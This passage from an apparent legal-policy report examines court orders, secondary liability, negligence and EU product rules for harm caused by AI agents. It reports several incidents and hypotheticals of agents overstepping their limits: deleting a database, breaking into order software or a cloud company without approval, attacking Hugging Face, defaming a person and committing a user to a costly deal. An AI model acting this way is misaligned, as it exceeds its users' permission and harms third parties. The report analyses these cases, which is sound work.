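### Cutting off payments

A harmful business's bank is one of its hardest parts to replace. Levchenko and colleagues showed this in *Click Trajectories* (2011), a study of the companies behind spam email. Over three months in 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam and followed them to shops selling medicines, counterfeit watches and pirated software. They then placed more than 100 orders to see which banks received the money.

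Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The sellers could buy a new domain or rent another server cheaply, but a new bank account for card payments took days or weeks to arrange and came with fees and a risk that the bank would withhold money. Few banks would take such customers.

*Priceless* (McCoy and colleagues, 2012) studied what happened when someone acted on this. It followed sellers of counterfeit medicines and software for two years, during which brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks, Visa and Mastercard. One person in the trade complained on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Banks closed sellers' accounts, and some sellers could no longer take cards.

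The sellers adapted by screening orders for likely test purchases, so the brand owners had to keep buying and complaining. The researchers did not assign the brand owners' complaints at random, so it is hard to separate the effect of those complaints from that of other changes in the trade. Still, the sellers' own complaints are good evidence that losing a bank hurt them in a way that losing a domain had not.

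The card networks acted under their contracts with the banks, without a court order. This saved time, but nobody outside the networks checked whether they had identified the right seller.

### Speed and substitutes

The number of substitutes matters together with the time it takes to act against each one. Suppose a wrongdoer always moves to a new service after losing the old one, and the victim then has to get a new order. In the long run:

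share of time that the harm continues = time to get a new order ÷ (time to get a new order + time to find a replacement)

Some invented figures show how much the two times matter.

| What the order cuts off | Time to get a new order | Time to find a replacement | Share of time the harm continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server | 2 days | 1 hour | 98% |
| A server, if the victim can add new ones to an existing order | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 33% |
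| A bank account | 2 days | 21 days | 9% |

Separate orders against each server would achieve almost nothing. Letting the victim add servers to an existing order, as the Canadian court did for Equustek in nine further orders, would help only if the additions were fast. The calculation leaves out the chance that the wrongdoer gives up, which is more likely when each move is expensive. It also leaves out the time needed to get the first order, which took Equustek 21 months from its first request to Google.

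A malicious agent's models and servers are usually easy to replace. The attackers behind LameHug had spare keys, and the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh already used several providers. Access to a particular target is often harder to replace. The furniture agent could run on any capable model, but it needed a credential for the shop's order system to cancel orders.

### What an order against an agent would need

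The following is an inference from these cases, not a description of existing orders.

| Who receives the order | What it would have to identify | What it could require | How the agent might continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model host | The customer's account or API key | Suspend the account and others that the same customer controls | With another host or a downloaded model |
| Cloud company | The server or the customer who rents it | Save the logs, then shut the server down | From a copy on another server |
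| Credential issuer | The credential and any others created from it | Revoke them all and reject actions still in the queue | With a stolen or newly issued credential |

If an order named only the model, its host could not tell which customer the order concerned, because millions may use that model. A victim rarely knows the customer's account or API key, and more often has an internet address and the times of the agent's visits. The victim might first need a *Norwich Pharmacal* order to make the cloud company disclose who rented the server, then another to learn which model host that customer used. If the model host had agreed to keep no records of the customer's requests, it might be unable to match them to the harm.

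The balance of convenience test would also be harder to satisfy than in *Equustek*. Google could remove Datalink's websites without affecting anyone else, whereas a model host might have to cut off every shop that shared the furniture agent's key. A court would probably prefer to order the deployer to suspend one shop's agent, or the order-software company to revoke one credential.

If the operator was malicious and could move quickly, the court would do better to order several companies to act at the same time, and it might have to do so without warning the operator. Courts can do this in urgent cases, but they hear only one side, as in *Hassell*. A short expiry date and a prompt hearing afterwards would limit the damage from a mistake.

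US courts have acted quickly against malicious software. In February 2010, Microsoft sued in federal court in Virginia to disable 277 web domains that criminals used to control Waledac, a network of infected computers. The judge granted the order the same day. VeriSign, which ran the registry for .com addresses, had to disconnect the domains although it had no part in the crime.

Microsoft also brought the closest case involving AI. In December 2024 it sued a group that had stolen its customers' API keys and used them to generate harmful images with models hosted on its cloud service. A court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. The people in the group chose the images themselves, so this was not an order to stop an autonomous agent. As the model host, Microsoft could cancel the stolen keys without a court's permission, but it needed that permission to seize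 the website.

An order could be useful even to a company that wants to help, because it would supply the authority that Perez found was often missing. A cloud company may suspect that a customer's agent is doing harm but fear a lawsuit if it shuts down the wrong server.

Even a same-day order would be too slow for many of the incidents of 2025 and 2026. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about 58 hours, which might have been long enough to get an order, but Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible. Orders are better suited to harm that continues for weeks, such as the network of fake dating profiles that ran on Claude, or a defamatory article that an agent has left online.

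A court could still help after a sudden loss if the loss can be reversed. When an agent deletes a database, for example, the court could order the host to keep any copy it would otherwise soon erase. Obeying would cost the host little and would not affect its other customers. The order would have to arrive before the copy was erased, which at Railway would mean within 48 hours.

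## Is a party liable because it could have stopped the harm and did not?

A company does not usually owe damages just because it could have stopped a harm. Courts generally require something more, such as that the company intended to help the wrongdoer or had a duty to protect the victim. The orders against Google and the UK internet providers required them to act in future, but not to pay for earlier harm. A victim seeking compensation from a company that ignored warnings needs a different legal rule. No court seems to have decided how any such rule applies to a company that hosts the model behind a customer's harmful agent.

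### Cox and the 163,148 notices

Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers in the United States. Sony and other music companies hired a firm to trace illegal music sharing to particular internet addresses, and over about two years the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), Cox sent a warning after the second notice about an account, suspended service after further notices, and considered ending service after 13.

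Cox ended service to only 32 subscribers for infringement, about one for every 5,100 notices. Over the same period it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also pointed to messages in which Cox employees put subscribers' payments ahead of acting on the notices. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified.

A jury held Cox liable for the infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement, because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

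On 25 March 2026 all nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intention in two ways:

- **Inducement:** the provider actively encouraged infringement, as the file-sharing company Grokster did by marketing its software for that purpose.
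- **A tailored service:** the service has no substantial lawful use. Sony itself had won on this point in 1984, when it was the defendant, because people could also use its Betamax video recorder lawfully.

Cox had done neither, so its knowledge and its failure to cut people off were not enough to make it liable. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) says the majority seems to have rejected the older test, under which a company could be liable for knowingly and materially contributing to infringement.

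### Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule would weaken providers' incentive to act. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects internet providers from copyright claims if they reasonably carry out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. A provider needs that protection only if it might otherwise be liable.

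Sotomayor wrote that under the majority's rule, a provider could safely sell a connection to someone who says another provider cut him off after years of piracy. Cox could also stop sending warnings. Cox's lawyer conceded that the statutory protection would no longer have any effect.

Thomas answered that the 1998 law only creates defences, and that failing to qualify for one does not count against a provider. This reading of the statute is reasonable, but it does not address her prediction about how providers will behave. They may still cut off pirates to protect their reputation or networks, but they have much less to fear from a lawsuit if they do not.

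### Helping a wrongdoer

Sotomayor would have decided the case under the general law on aiding and abetting. The leading recent decision is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove the group.

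The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. To aid and abet a wrongful act, a company must consciously and culpably take part in it so as to help it succeed. The platforms had given the group no special treatment, and their connection to that attack was remote. The court left open the possibility of liability in other cases, such as when a company supplies something unusually dangerous to a known terrorist group.

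Sotomayor explained that a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may be liable even without wanting the shooting. Cox knew much less. After three notices about one family's connection, she wrote, Cox would know that someone was almost certain to use it for piracy again, but not whether that person was a member of the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

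She also drew on *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), in which the court rejected a claim that gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. The manufacturers sold to distributors they did not control, who then sold to dealers. Mexico had not shown that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law. A developer that sells model access to a deployer could make a similar argument if it does not know which of the deployer's customers is causing harm.

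### Having the power to stop it, and profiting

Vicarious copyright liability comes closest to making a company liable because it could have stopped the harm, since the company need not have known about the infringement or intended it. The copyright owner must show that the company had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement.

Both parts were present in *A&M Records v. Napster*, decided by a federal appeals court in 2001. Napster let people copy music from one another's computers. It ran a central index of the files, so it could search for infringing songs by name, and it had reserved the right to block users. It had little revenue, but its future income depended on attracting more users, and free music attracted them. The court held that Napster was probably liable, taking into account that its system could search file names but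 could not check the files' contents.

Sony won on the same theory before the jury in *Cox* but lost on appeal. The appeals court held that Cox had no direct financial interest in the infringement, because subscribers paid for internet access whether or not they pirated music. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case. The test therefore requires both the ability to stop the harm and a direct financial interest in it, so a company that charges everyone a flat fee may escape liability even if it could have stopped the harm.

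### Losing protection in the EU

A host in the EU has more reason to act on a notice. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a company that stores information for its customers is not liable for illegal content of theirs that it does not know about. Once it knows, it stays protected only if it quickly removes the content or disables access to it. A notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

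A host that ignores such a notice loses its immunity, but that alone does not make it liable. Under the Act's preamble, other EU laws and national law determine liability. If a host ignores a notice about a defamatory article, for example, the victim must still show that national defamation law makes the host responsible for the article.

Some laws do make a party liable for failing to stop harm. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about YouTube, that a platform can itself infringe copyright if it knows of a specific illegal upload and does not promptly delete or block it. The US law of 1998 is structured similarly to Article 6, but after *Cox* little liability remains for it to protect against.

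The contrast is weaker for internet providers. Article 4 of the Digital Services Act protects companies that merely carry traffic, whatever they know about it, so Cox would probably not have owed damages in the EU either.

### When a developer's own monitoring showed danger

A company is negligent if it owes the victim a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care and so causes the harm, even if it did not intend to help a wrongdoer. The duty is often the hardest part to establish, because US law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else. One exception comes from *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect that person.

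Several lawsuits against OpenAI would apply a similar duty to a developer whose own monitoring detected danger. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that OpenAI's system had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, yet ChatGPT kept talking to him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI could block such conversations, as it already did with requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards.

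The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among the cases to be handled jointly. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before one judge in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If that argument succeeds, the families could lose their product liability claims but would keep their negligence claims.

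In another San Francisco case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fuelled the delusions of an ex-boyfriend who was stalking her. According to her complaint, OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", and an employee restored it the next day. She also accuses OpenAI of ignoring three warnings, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*. If she is right, restoring his access is harder to defend than never having noticed him.

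In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That temporary order did not decide whether OpenAI owed her anything.

Cutting off an account may not end the danger. About eight months before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI banned the shooter's account. The victims' families say OpenAI was negligent because it had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the police, according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it had considered a referral but had seen no credible risk of serious physical harm. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised.

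Further lawsuits in September added the allegation that OpenAI's public relations officials overrode its safety team, which had recommended telling the police, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If the families prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody there saw a serious risk. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the US judge to send the cases to Canada, where most of the witnesses are.

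In a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This defence should be stronger where OpenAI's own staff had not identified the user as dangerous.

No court seems to have ruled on whether a developer owes outsiders a duty because of what its monitoring found. The rulings so far have mostly been procedural. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge ruled that a similar case in state court did not justify dismissing or pausing a murder-suicide case, according to Courthouse News.

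In all these cases ChatGPT talked to people, who then harmed themselves or others. The lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 do involve agents. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. But they also cite rogue agents, including those that attacked Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These claims concern agents that OpenAI ran itself, so they would not settle what it owes when a customer runs the agent.

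### Three notices about an agent

Suppose a developer hosts its own model and charges customers for each request. At 06:00 on Monday, one customer's agent breaks into the systems of the order-software company from the furniture case and starts deleting records. The software company warns the developer three times.

| Time of notice | What the company sends | What the developer can work out |
|---|---|---|
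| Monday, 09:00 | The times of the attack and the address of the agent's server | Very little, because the server belongs to a cloud company |
| Monday, 13:00 | Part of an API key that the agent left in a file | Which customer's account is involved, and what the agent has been asking the model |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | New logs that match the account's requests | That the attack is continuing |

The developer could suspend the account in minutes but does nothing. The order-software company finally shuts the agent out at 21:00 on Tuesday. The results below are inferences from the existing rules.

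| Rule | What the order-software company would have to show | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory copyright liability after *Cox* | The developer encouraged the infringement or sold a service with no substantial lawful use | The developer is not liable |
| Aiding and abetting | The developer meant to help the attack succeed | Probably not liable, but the claim is stronger than the one against Cox |
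| Vicarious copyright liability | The developer could supervise the customer and profited directly from the infringement | Arguable |
| Article 6 | The developer hosted the customer's illegal content, knew about it and acted too slowly | Any immunity is probably lost by Monday evening, but another law must create the liability |
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty, was careless and caused the loss | Undecided, and probably the company's best claim |

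The two copyright rules apply directly only if the agent copies protected work, such as the company's software. If it does, the developer's practice of charging by the request could matter, because the developer earns more the longer the attack lasts, whereas Cox earned the same from a pirate as from any other customer. A court might still regard the developer's extra income as trivial, or as payment for an ordinary service.

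On a claim of aiding and abetting, the developer knows far more than Cox did. By Monday afternoon it can identify the account and read the agent's requests, unless it has agreed to keep no records. But the developer is liable only if it assisted a wrong that someone else committed. If the customer ordered the attack, the customer is the wrongdoer. If the customer only asked for a price comparison and the agent broke in on its own, there may be no intentional wrongdoer to assist, so the rule fits less well the more independently the agent acts.

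Article 6 may not protect the developer either, because it covers companies that store information their customers provide, and the developer's model produced the commands itself. A cloud company storing the agent's program would have a better claim to that protection, but could lose it by ignoring a clear notice.

### What reasonable care would require

Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks US courts are unlikely to make AI companies pay for harm when they were not at fault if the courts consider AI socially useful. The order-software company would then have to show that the AI company was careless, for example in testing or monitoring, while standards for AI safety are still developing.

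US courts sometimes assess carelessness by a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company should take a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose the attack costs the order-software company $2,000 an hour, and the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the notice is right. The expected harm is $1,000 an hour. If suspension would cost the customer $500 an hour, the developer should suspend it. But if ten shops share the key and each would lose $500 an hour, suspension would cost $5,000 an hour, more than the attack. The developer could then reasonably leave the key active, but its failure to phone the deployer would be hard to excuse.

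The developer would not owe compensation for the whole attack. If a careful developer would have suspended the account by 14:00 on Monday, this developer's delay accounts for 31 of the 39 hours. It might not owe compensation even for those 31 hours if the agent could have switched to another model within minutes, because the attack would have continued anyway.

The claim could also fail because of the kind of loss. US courts often refuse negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers because of a gas leak. The families suing OpenAI over deaths do not have this problem, but a company that lost sales because of an agent's conduct might. If an agent deleted a company's records, the case could depend on whether those records count as damaged property.

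### Is a model host like an internet provider?

A developer that hosts a model resembles Cox in some ways. Both sell a general service that most customers use lawfully, and both could cut off innocent people by cutting off one wrongdoer. A company that rents out servers without supplying the model resembles Cox more closely, because it does not choose what the agent does.

But Cox only carried its subscribers' traffic, whereas the developer's model chooses the agent's next step. The developer also trained the model and can make it refuse a single request without closing the account. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model falls between Cox and the developer, because its computers produce the commands but it did not train the model.

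These differences might not change the result under *Cox*. Thomas described how little internet providers know and control, but his holding depends on intention, and an ordinary model host does not intend its customers to break the law. The differences matter more in a negligence claim. The developer's own system is producing the harmful commands, so the order-software company could argue that it is asking the developer to stop causing harm rather than rescue a stranger.

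The developer could argue, as Perplexity did in the Amazon case, that it only sent instructions. But the ruling in that case concerned anti-hacking law and did not decide the question of negligence.

Liability based on knowledge could also discourage developers from looking for harm. The lawsuits against OpenAI rely heavily on what its own systems flagged, and a developer that monitored less would create less evidence against itself. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act partly addresses this problem, because a company does not lose its immunity merely by searching for illegal content in good faith. Courts applying negligence law can address it by asking what a careful developer would have noticed, but they would then have to decide how closely a developer must watch its customers, including those whose records it has promised not to keep.

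## Who can be made to pay, and should it be the party that can stop the agent?

A customer can usually get compensation most easily from the business it dealt with, even if another company was better able to stop the agent. People who had no dealings with anyone in the supply chain generally have to prove that somebody was careless, and the party they can identify may have no money. Large developers have money, but courts have not settled what a developer owes to people harmed by its customer's agent.

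### The compensation test, party by party

The entries below are inferences from general contract and negligence law, because courts have decided few cases about agents.

| Party | Who has the clearest claim against it | Can it pay? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Its own customers | Usually, if it is a large company | Contracts limit customers' claims, and outsiders must show that it owed them a duty |
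| Fine-tuner | Companies that bought the changed model | Often not | It may be anonymous or have given the model away |
| Deployer | Businesses that subscribe to its agent | A start-up may not | Caps and disclaimers in the contract |
| End user | Its own customers | A business perhaps, an individual often not | Outsiders must show that it was careless |
| Host of the server or data | Its own customers | Usually | It did not choose what the agent did |

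In the furniture case, a customer whose order disappears can demand a refund from the shop without knowing that an agent was involved. The shop can then try to recover its loss from the deployer, and the deployer from the developer.

The outsiders harmed in the incidents of 2026 did not have equal chances of being compensated. Hugging Face could identify OpenAI, which had run the agents itself and could afford to pay. In a lawsuit, Hugging Face would mainly have to prove carelessness and a loss that the court would compensate. Scott Shambaugh might have had a defamation claim over the article about him, but the agent's operator was anonymous. The stranger in Melbourne lost a place on a gym's waiting list, which is worth too little to justify a lawsuit.

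### Blaming the software

In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, that passengers could buy a full-price ticket and claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, which in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

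Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or trained its model. A customer of the furniture shop could likewise argue that the shop is responsible for its agent. But the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. The claim also relied on Air Canada's duty to its own customer, so someone who was not the shop's customer would still have to establish that the shop owed them a duty.

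California has since passed a broader rule, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. Under it, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). The law therefore reaches developers, fine-tuners, deployers and end users, but it does not make any of them automatically liable. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the blame with someone else.

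An agent can also cause a loss by making a bad deal. Yao recounts a March 2026 New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay for it, but eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

A Singapore case shows how hard it can be to get out of such a deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate because of a technical fault. The court upheld the trades because the programmer on the winning side had not known of the mistake when writing the program. IMDA considers it an open question whether courts would apply this reasoning to agents, which can make choices that no programmer considered.

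### Caps, disclaimers and insurance

Software suppliers commonly cap what they will pay a customer at the previous year's fees. Suppose the furniture shop pays the deployer $200 a month and loses $300 of profit on each of the 120 orders it cannot restore. The shop would lose $36,000, but the cap would be $2,400. The deployer's contract with the developer probably contains a similar cap, so the deployer would have to use its own money to compensate the shop fully.

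A contract normally binds only its parties, so an outsider is not bound by a liability cap but cannot enforce the contract's promises either. IMDA's working group worried that each company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the consumer with all the risk. Singapore limits some disclaimers by statute. The group also doubted how much a general warning helps when an agent can do so many different things.

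Contracts can also make harm reversible. In one of the group's examples, a company lets agents buy goods and has staff review the purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within that week. For the shop, a similar term in its suppliers' contracts might be worth more than a higher cap.

Insurance could pay where a deployer or shop cannot, but some insurers have started to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and property damage and often would not have covered a lost sofa order anyway. An exclusion in professional liability insurance would matter more to a deployer, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted one. Deployers can still buy separate cover for AI failures from Munich Re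 and others, but they can no longer assume that an ordinary policy is enough.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets some victims claim compensation without proving carelessness. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A manufacturer cannot avoid this liability by contract. If several companies are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them.

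DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the Directive treats a developer of software, including an AI system, as a manufacturer. The deployer in the furniture case would therefore be the agent's manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and was integrated under the control of the product's manufacturer. The model would probably count as such a component.

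Under the Directive, a product is within the "manufacturer's control" if the manufacturer makes or consents to changes to it or the addition of a component, or if the manufacturer can supply software updates. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The Directive therefore comes close to making companies pay for problems they could have ended, but its test is whether a company can update a product, not whether it can stop it. A cloud company might be able to shut down an agent without being able to change its code.

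A fine-tuner becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others. A change can count as substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. This test should cover dangerous changes, such as removing a model's refusals, that fall below the computing threshold in the AI Act guidelines.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a fine-tuned model online is probably exempt, but a company that builds the model into a paid agent is liable for the model's defects. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a company that gives away a model's weights and sells access to the same model. Restrictive licences such as Kimi K3's may also disqualify a model, because the exemption covers only software that users are free to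 use, change and share.

The greatest limitation is the kind of loss covered. Only individuals can claim, and only for:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

Hardly any of the agent incidents described so far would clearly have led to compensation under the Directive, even if it had applied to them. PocketOS could not have claimed for its database, because it is a company and used the data for business. The sofa customer lost an order rather than property. Summer Yue's deleted emails might have qualified if they were purely personal, but a victim who can restore data free of charge has not necessarily suffered a loss.

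The Directive makes proof easier for victims who qualify. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. However, many EU countries let a manufacturer defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of unpredictable agents may often try this defence.

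### Who pays for Alice's agent?

IMDA's working group applied negligence and strict liability to its hypothetical case of Alice, whose agent breaks into a cloud company, Z, to get the details it needs to book a class. Company Y, the deployer, provides the agent under terms that include a warning that it may act unexpectedly and make Alice responsible for whatever it does. The break-in prolongs an outage at Z and exposes documents belonging to Z's other customers, some of whom lose money to identity thieves. Z and those customers want compensation.

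To sue for negligence, they would first have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care. The group generally agreed that harm to them was foreseeable, but Y had no close relationship with them, and a duty to them might amount to a duty to the whole world. One answer is that software companies intend large numbers of people to use their products and already have to fix security flaws after release. The group thought such a duty would need limits.

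They would then have to show that somebody had been careless.

| Party | What it might reasonably have done | Difficulty for the claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclose remaining weaknesses | It could not anticipate every use |
| Supplier of the browser tool | Block websites known to be harmful | The tool worked correctly |
| Y, the deployer | Test the agent, build in approval steps and explain the risks | It gave a warning |
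| Alice, the end user | Tell the agent to ask first, and monitor it | She gave that instruction, and was asleep |
| Z, the cloud company | Block agents or guard against them | It had standard security |

Z may recover less in damages if it was careless in protecting itself. The group wondered whether companies should take special measures against agents, such as tests that only people can pass. The expectation that they should will probably grow as agents become common, but it would make victims pay for defences against other companies' products.

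The agent's written reasoning might help prove what caused the break-in. It suggests that the agent knowingly went ahead without Alice's approval, so a better instruction from her would probably have made no difference. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached a decision, so a court could not simply accept it. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks courts don't always need to look inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. Breaking into a cloud company looks similarly clear, although the inference would not show which company in the chain was at fault.

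The law also limits compensation to foreseeable types of harm, though the way the harm came about normally need not be foreseeable. For example, a company that deploys a trading agent can foresee that others may lose money, even if it never imagined that the agent would steal from their accounts. Some members of the group went further and argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so nobody can call that unpredictability unforeseeable. Others doubted that an ordinary personal assistant's turn to hacking was foreseeable in any useful sense.

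The group accepted that the break-in could have happened even if everyone took reasonable care. Under negligence law, Z and its customers would then bear their own losses.

Strict liability would make someone pay without proof of fault. The developer, Y and other listed companies could share the liability, and a victim could claim from any of them. The companies would then divide the cost among themselves, perhaps according to how much control each had. Because a dispute over that division could take years and require expert evidence, the group also considered naming one company to pay first.

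Suppose Z loses $100,000 and the law requires Y to pay first. A court later decides that the developer was responsible for half of the loss and the browser tool's supplier for a tenth. Y would recover $60,000 from them and bear the other $40,000. But if Y had only $30,000, Z might never get the rest. The company that pays first therefore needs money or insurance. The group suggested choosing that company by its financial capability or by its closeness to the harm, but closeness could select a company that cannot pay.

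Supporters in the group thought that strict liability would spare victims from tracing fault through an opaque system. Opponents feared unlimited liability for harms that spread unpredictably. They also feared that it would weaken the incentive to be careful (moral hazard), because users might supervise their agents less if somebody else paid for the harm, and companies that had invested in safety would be liable on the same terms as those that had not. The point about companies is weaker than it sounds, because a safer company causes fewer accidents and so pays less in total, even if it has no defence when an accident happens.

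The group discussed several compromises. A law could apply strict liability only to risky uses or products sold to consumers, cap damages, or limit liability for indirect harm. For example, Y might have to compensate Z but not the people whose data Z held, although those people are the victims least able to protect themselves. The group, which included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, did not recommend a particular rule.

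### Proposals in the United States

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks support holding developers financially responsible. But few precedents show who must pay for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful a company must be, so existing law may deter less than its supporters expect.

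Three members of Congress, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This rule would suit a case like the attack on Hugging Face better than the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people chose the targets. PocketOS might not benefit, because it was a user of the agent rather than a third party, but the car rental companies that depended on PocketOS might.

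The Act would also include emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). That authority would supply some of the missing legal power to intervene, but it is aimed at models that pose a serious and immediate danger, so a furniture shop's agent would not qualify.

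Other proposals differ over who should pay. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable. The bill would also void contracts that require others to reimburse the developer, so that it could not use its bargaining power to pass the cost to a small deployer.

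### Why a party's wealth affects its care

Economists and lawyers studied who should pay for accidents long before AI agents existed. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, and so should often place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can reduce this total most cheaply. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison.

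The cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, need not be the party best able to stop the agent. A developer may be able to prevent a dangerous behavior most cheaply in training, a deployer can most easily limit cancellations to 50 an hour, and a shop can issue a password that only lets the agent read orders. In the PocketOS case, the cheapest precaution may have been Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, though Railway had supplied neither the agent nor its model. The cheapest cost avoider may therefore differ from one precaution to the next.

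Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that a party that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent that harm, because bankruptcy limits its loss. It also has too little reason to buy insurance.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The expected loss, the average over many such cases, is 100. A confirmation step costing 10 would halve the chance, reducing the expected loss by 50, so it is worth having. But if the deployer has assets of only 150, it can lose no more than that. The step would reduce the deployer's own expected loss from 15 to 7.5, which is less than the 10 it would spend, so it skips the step.

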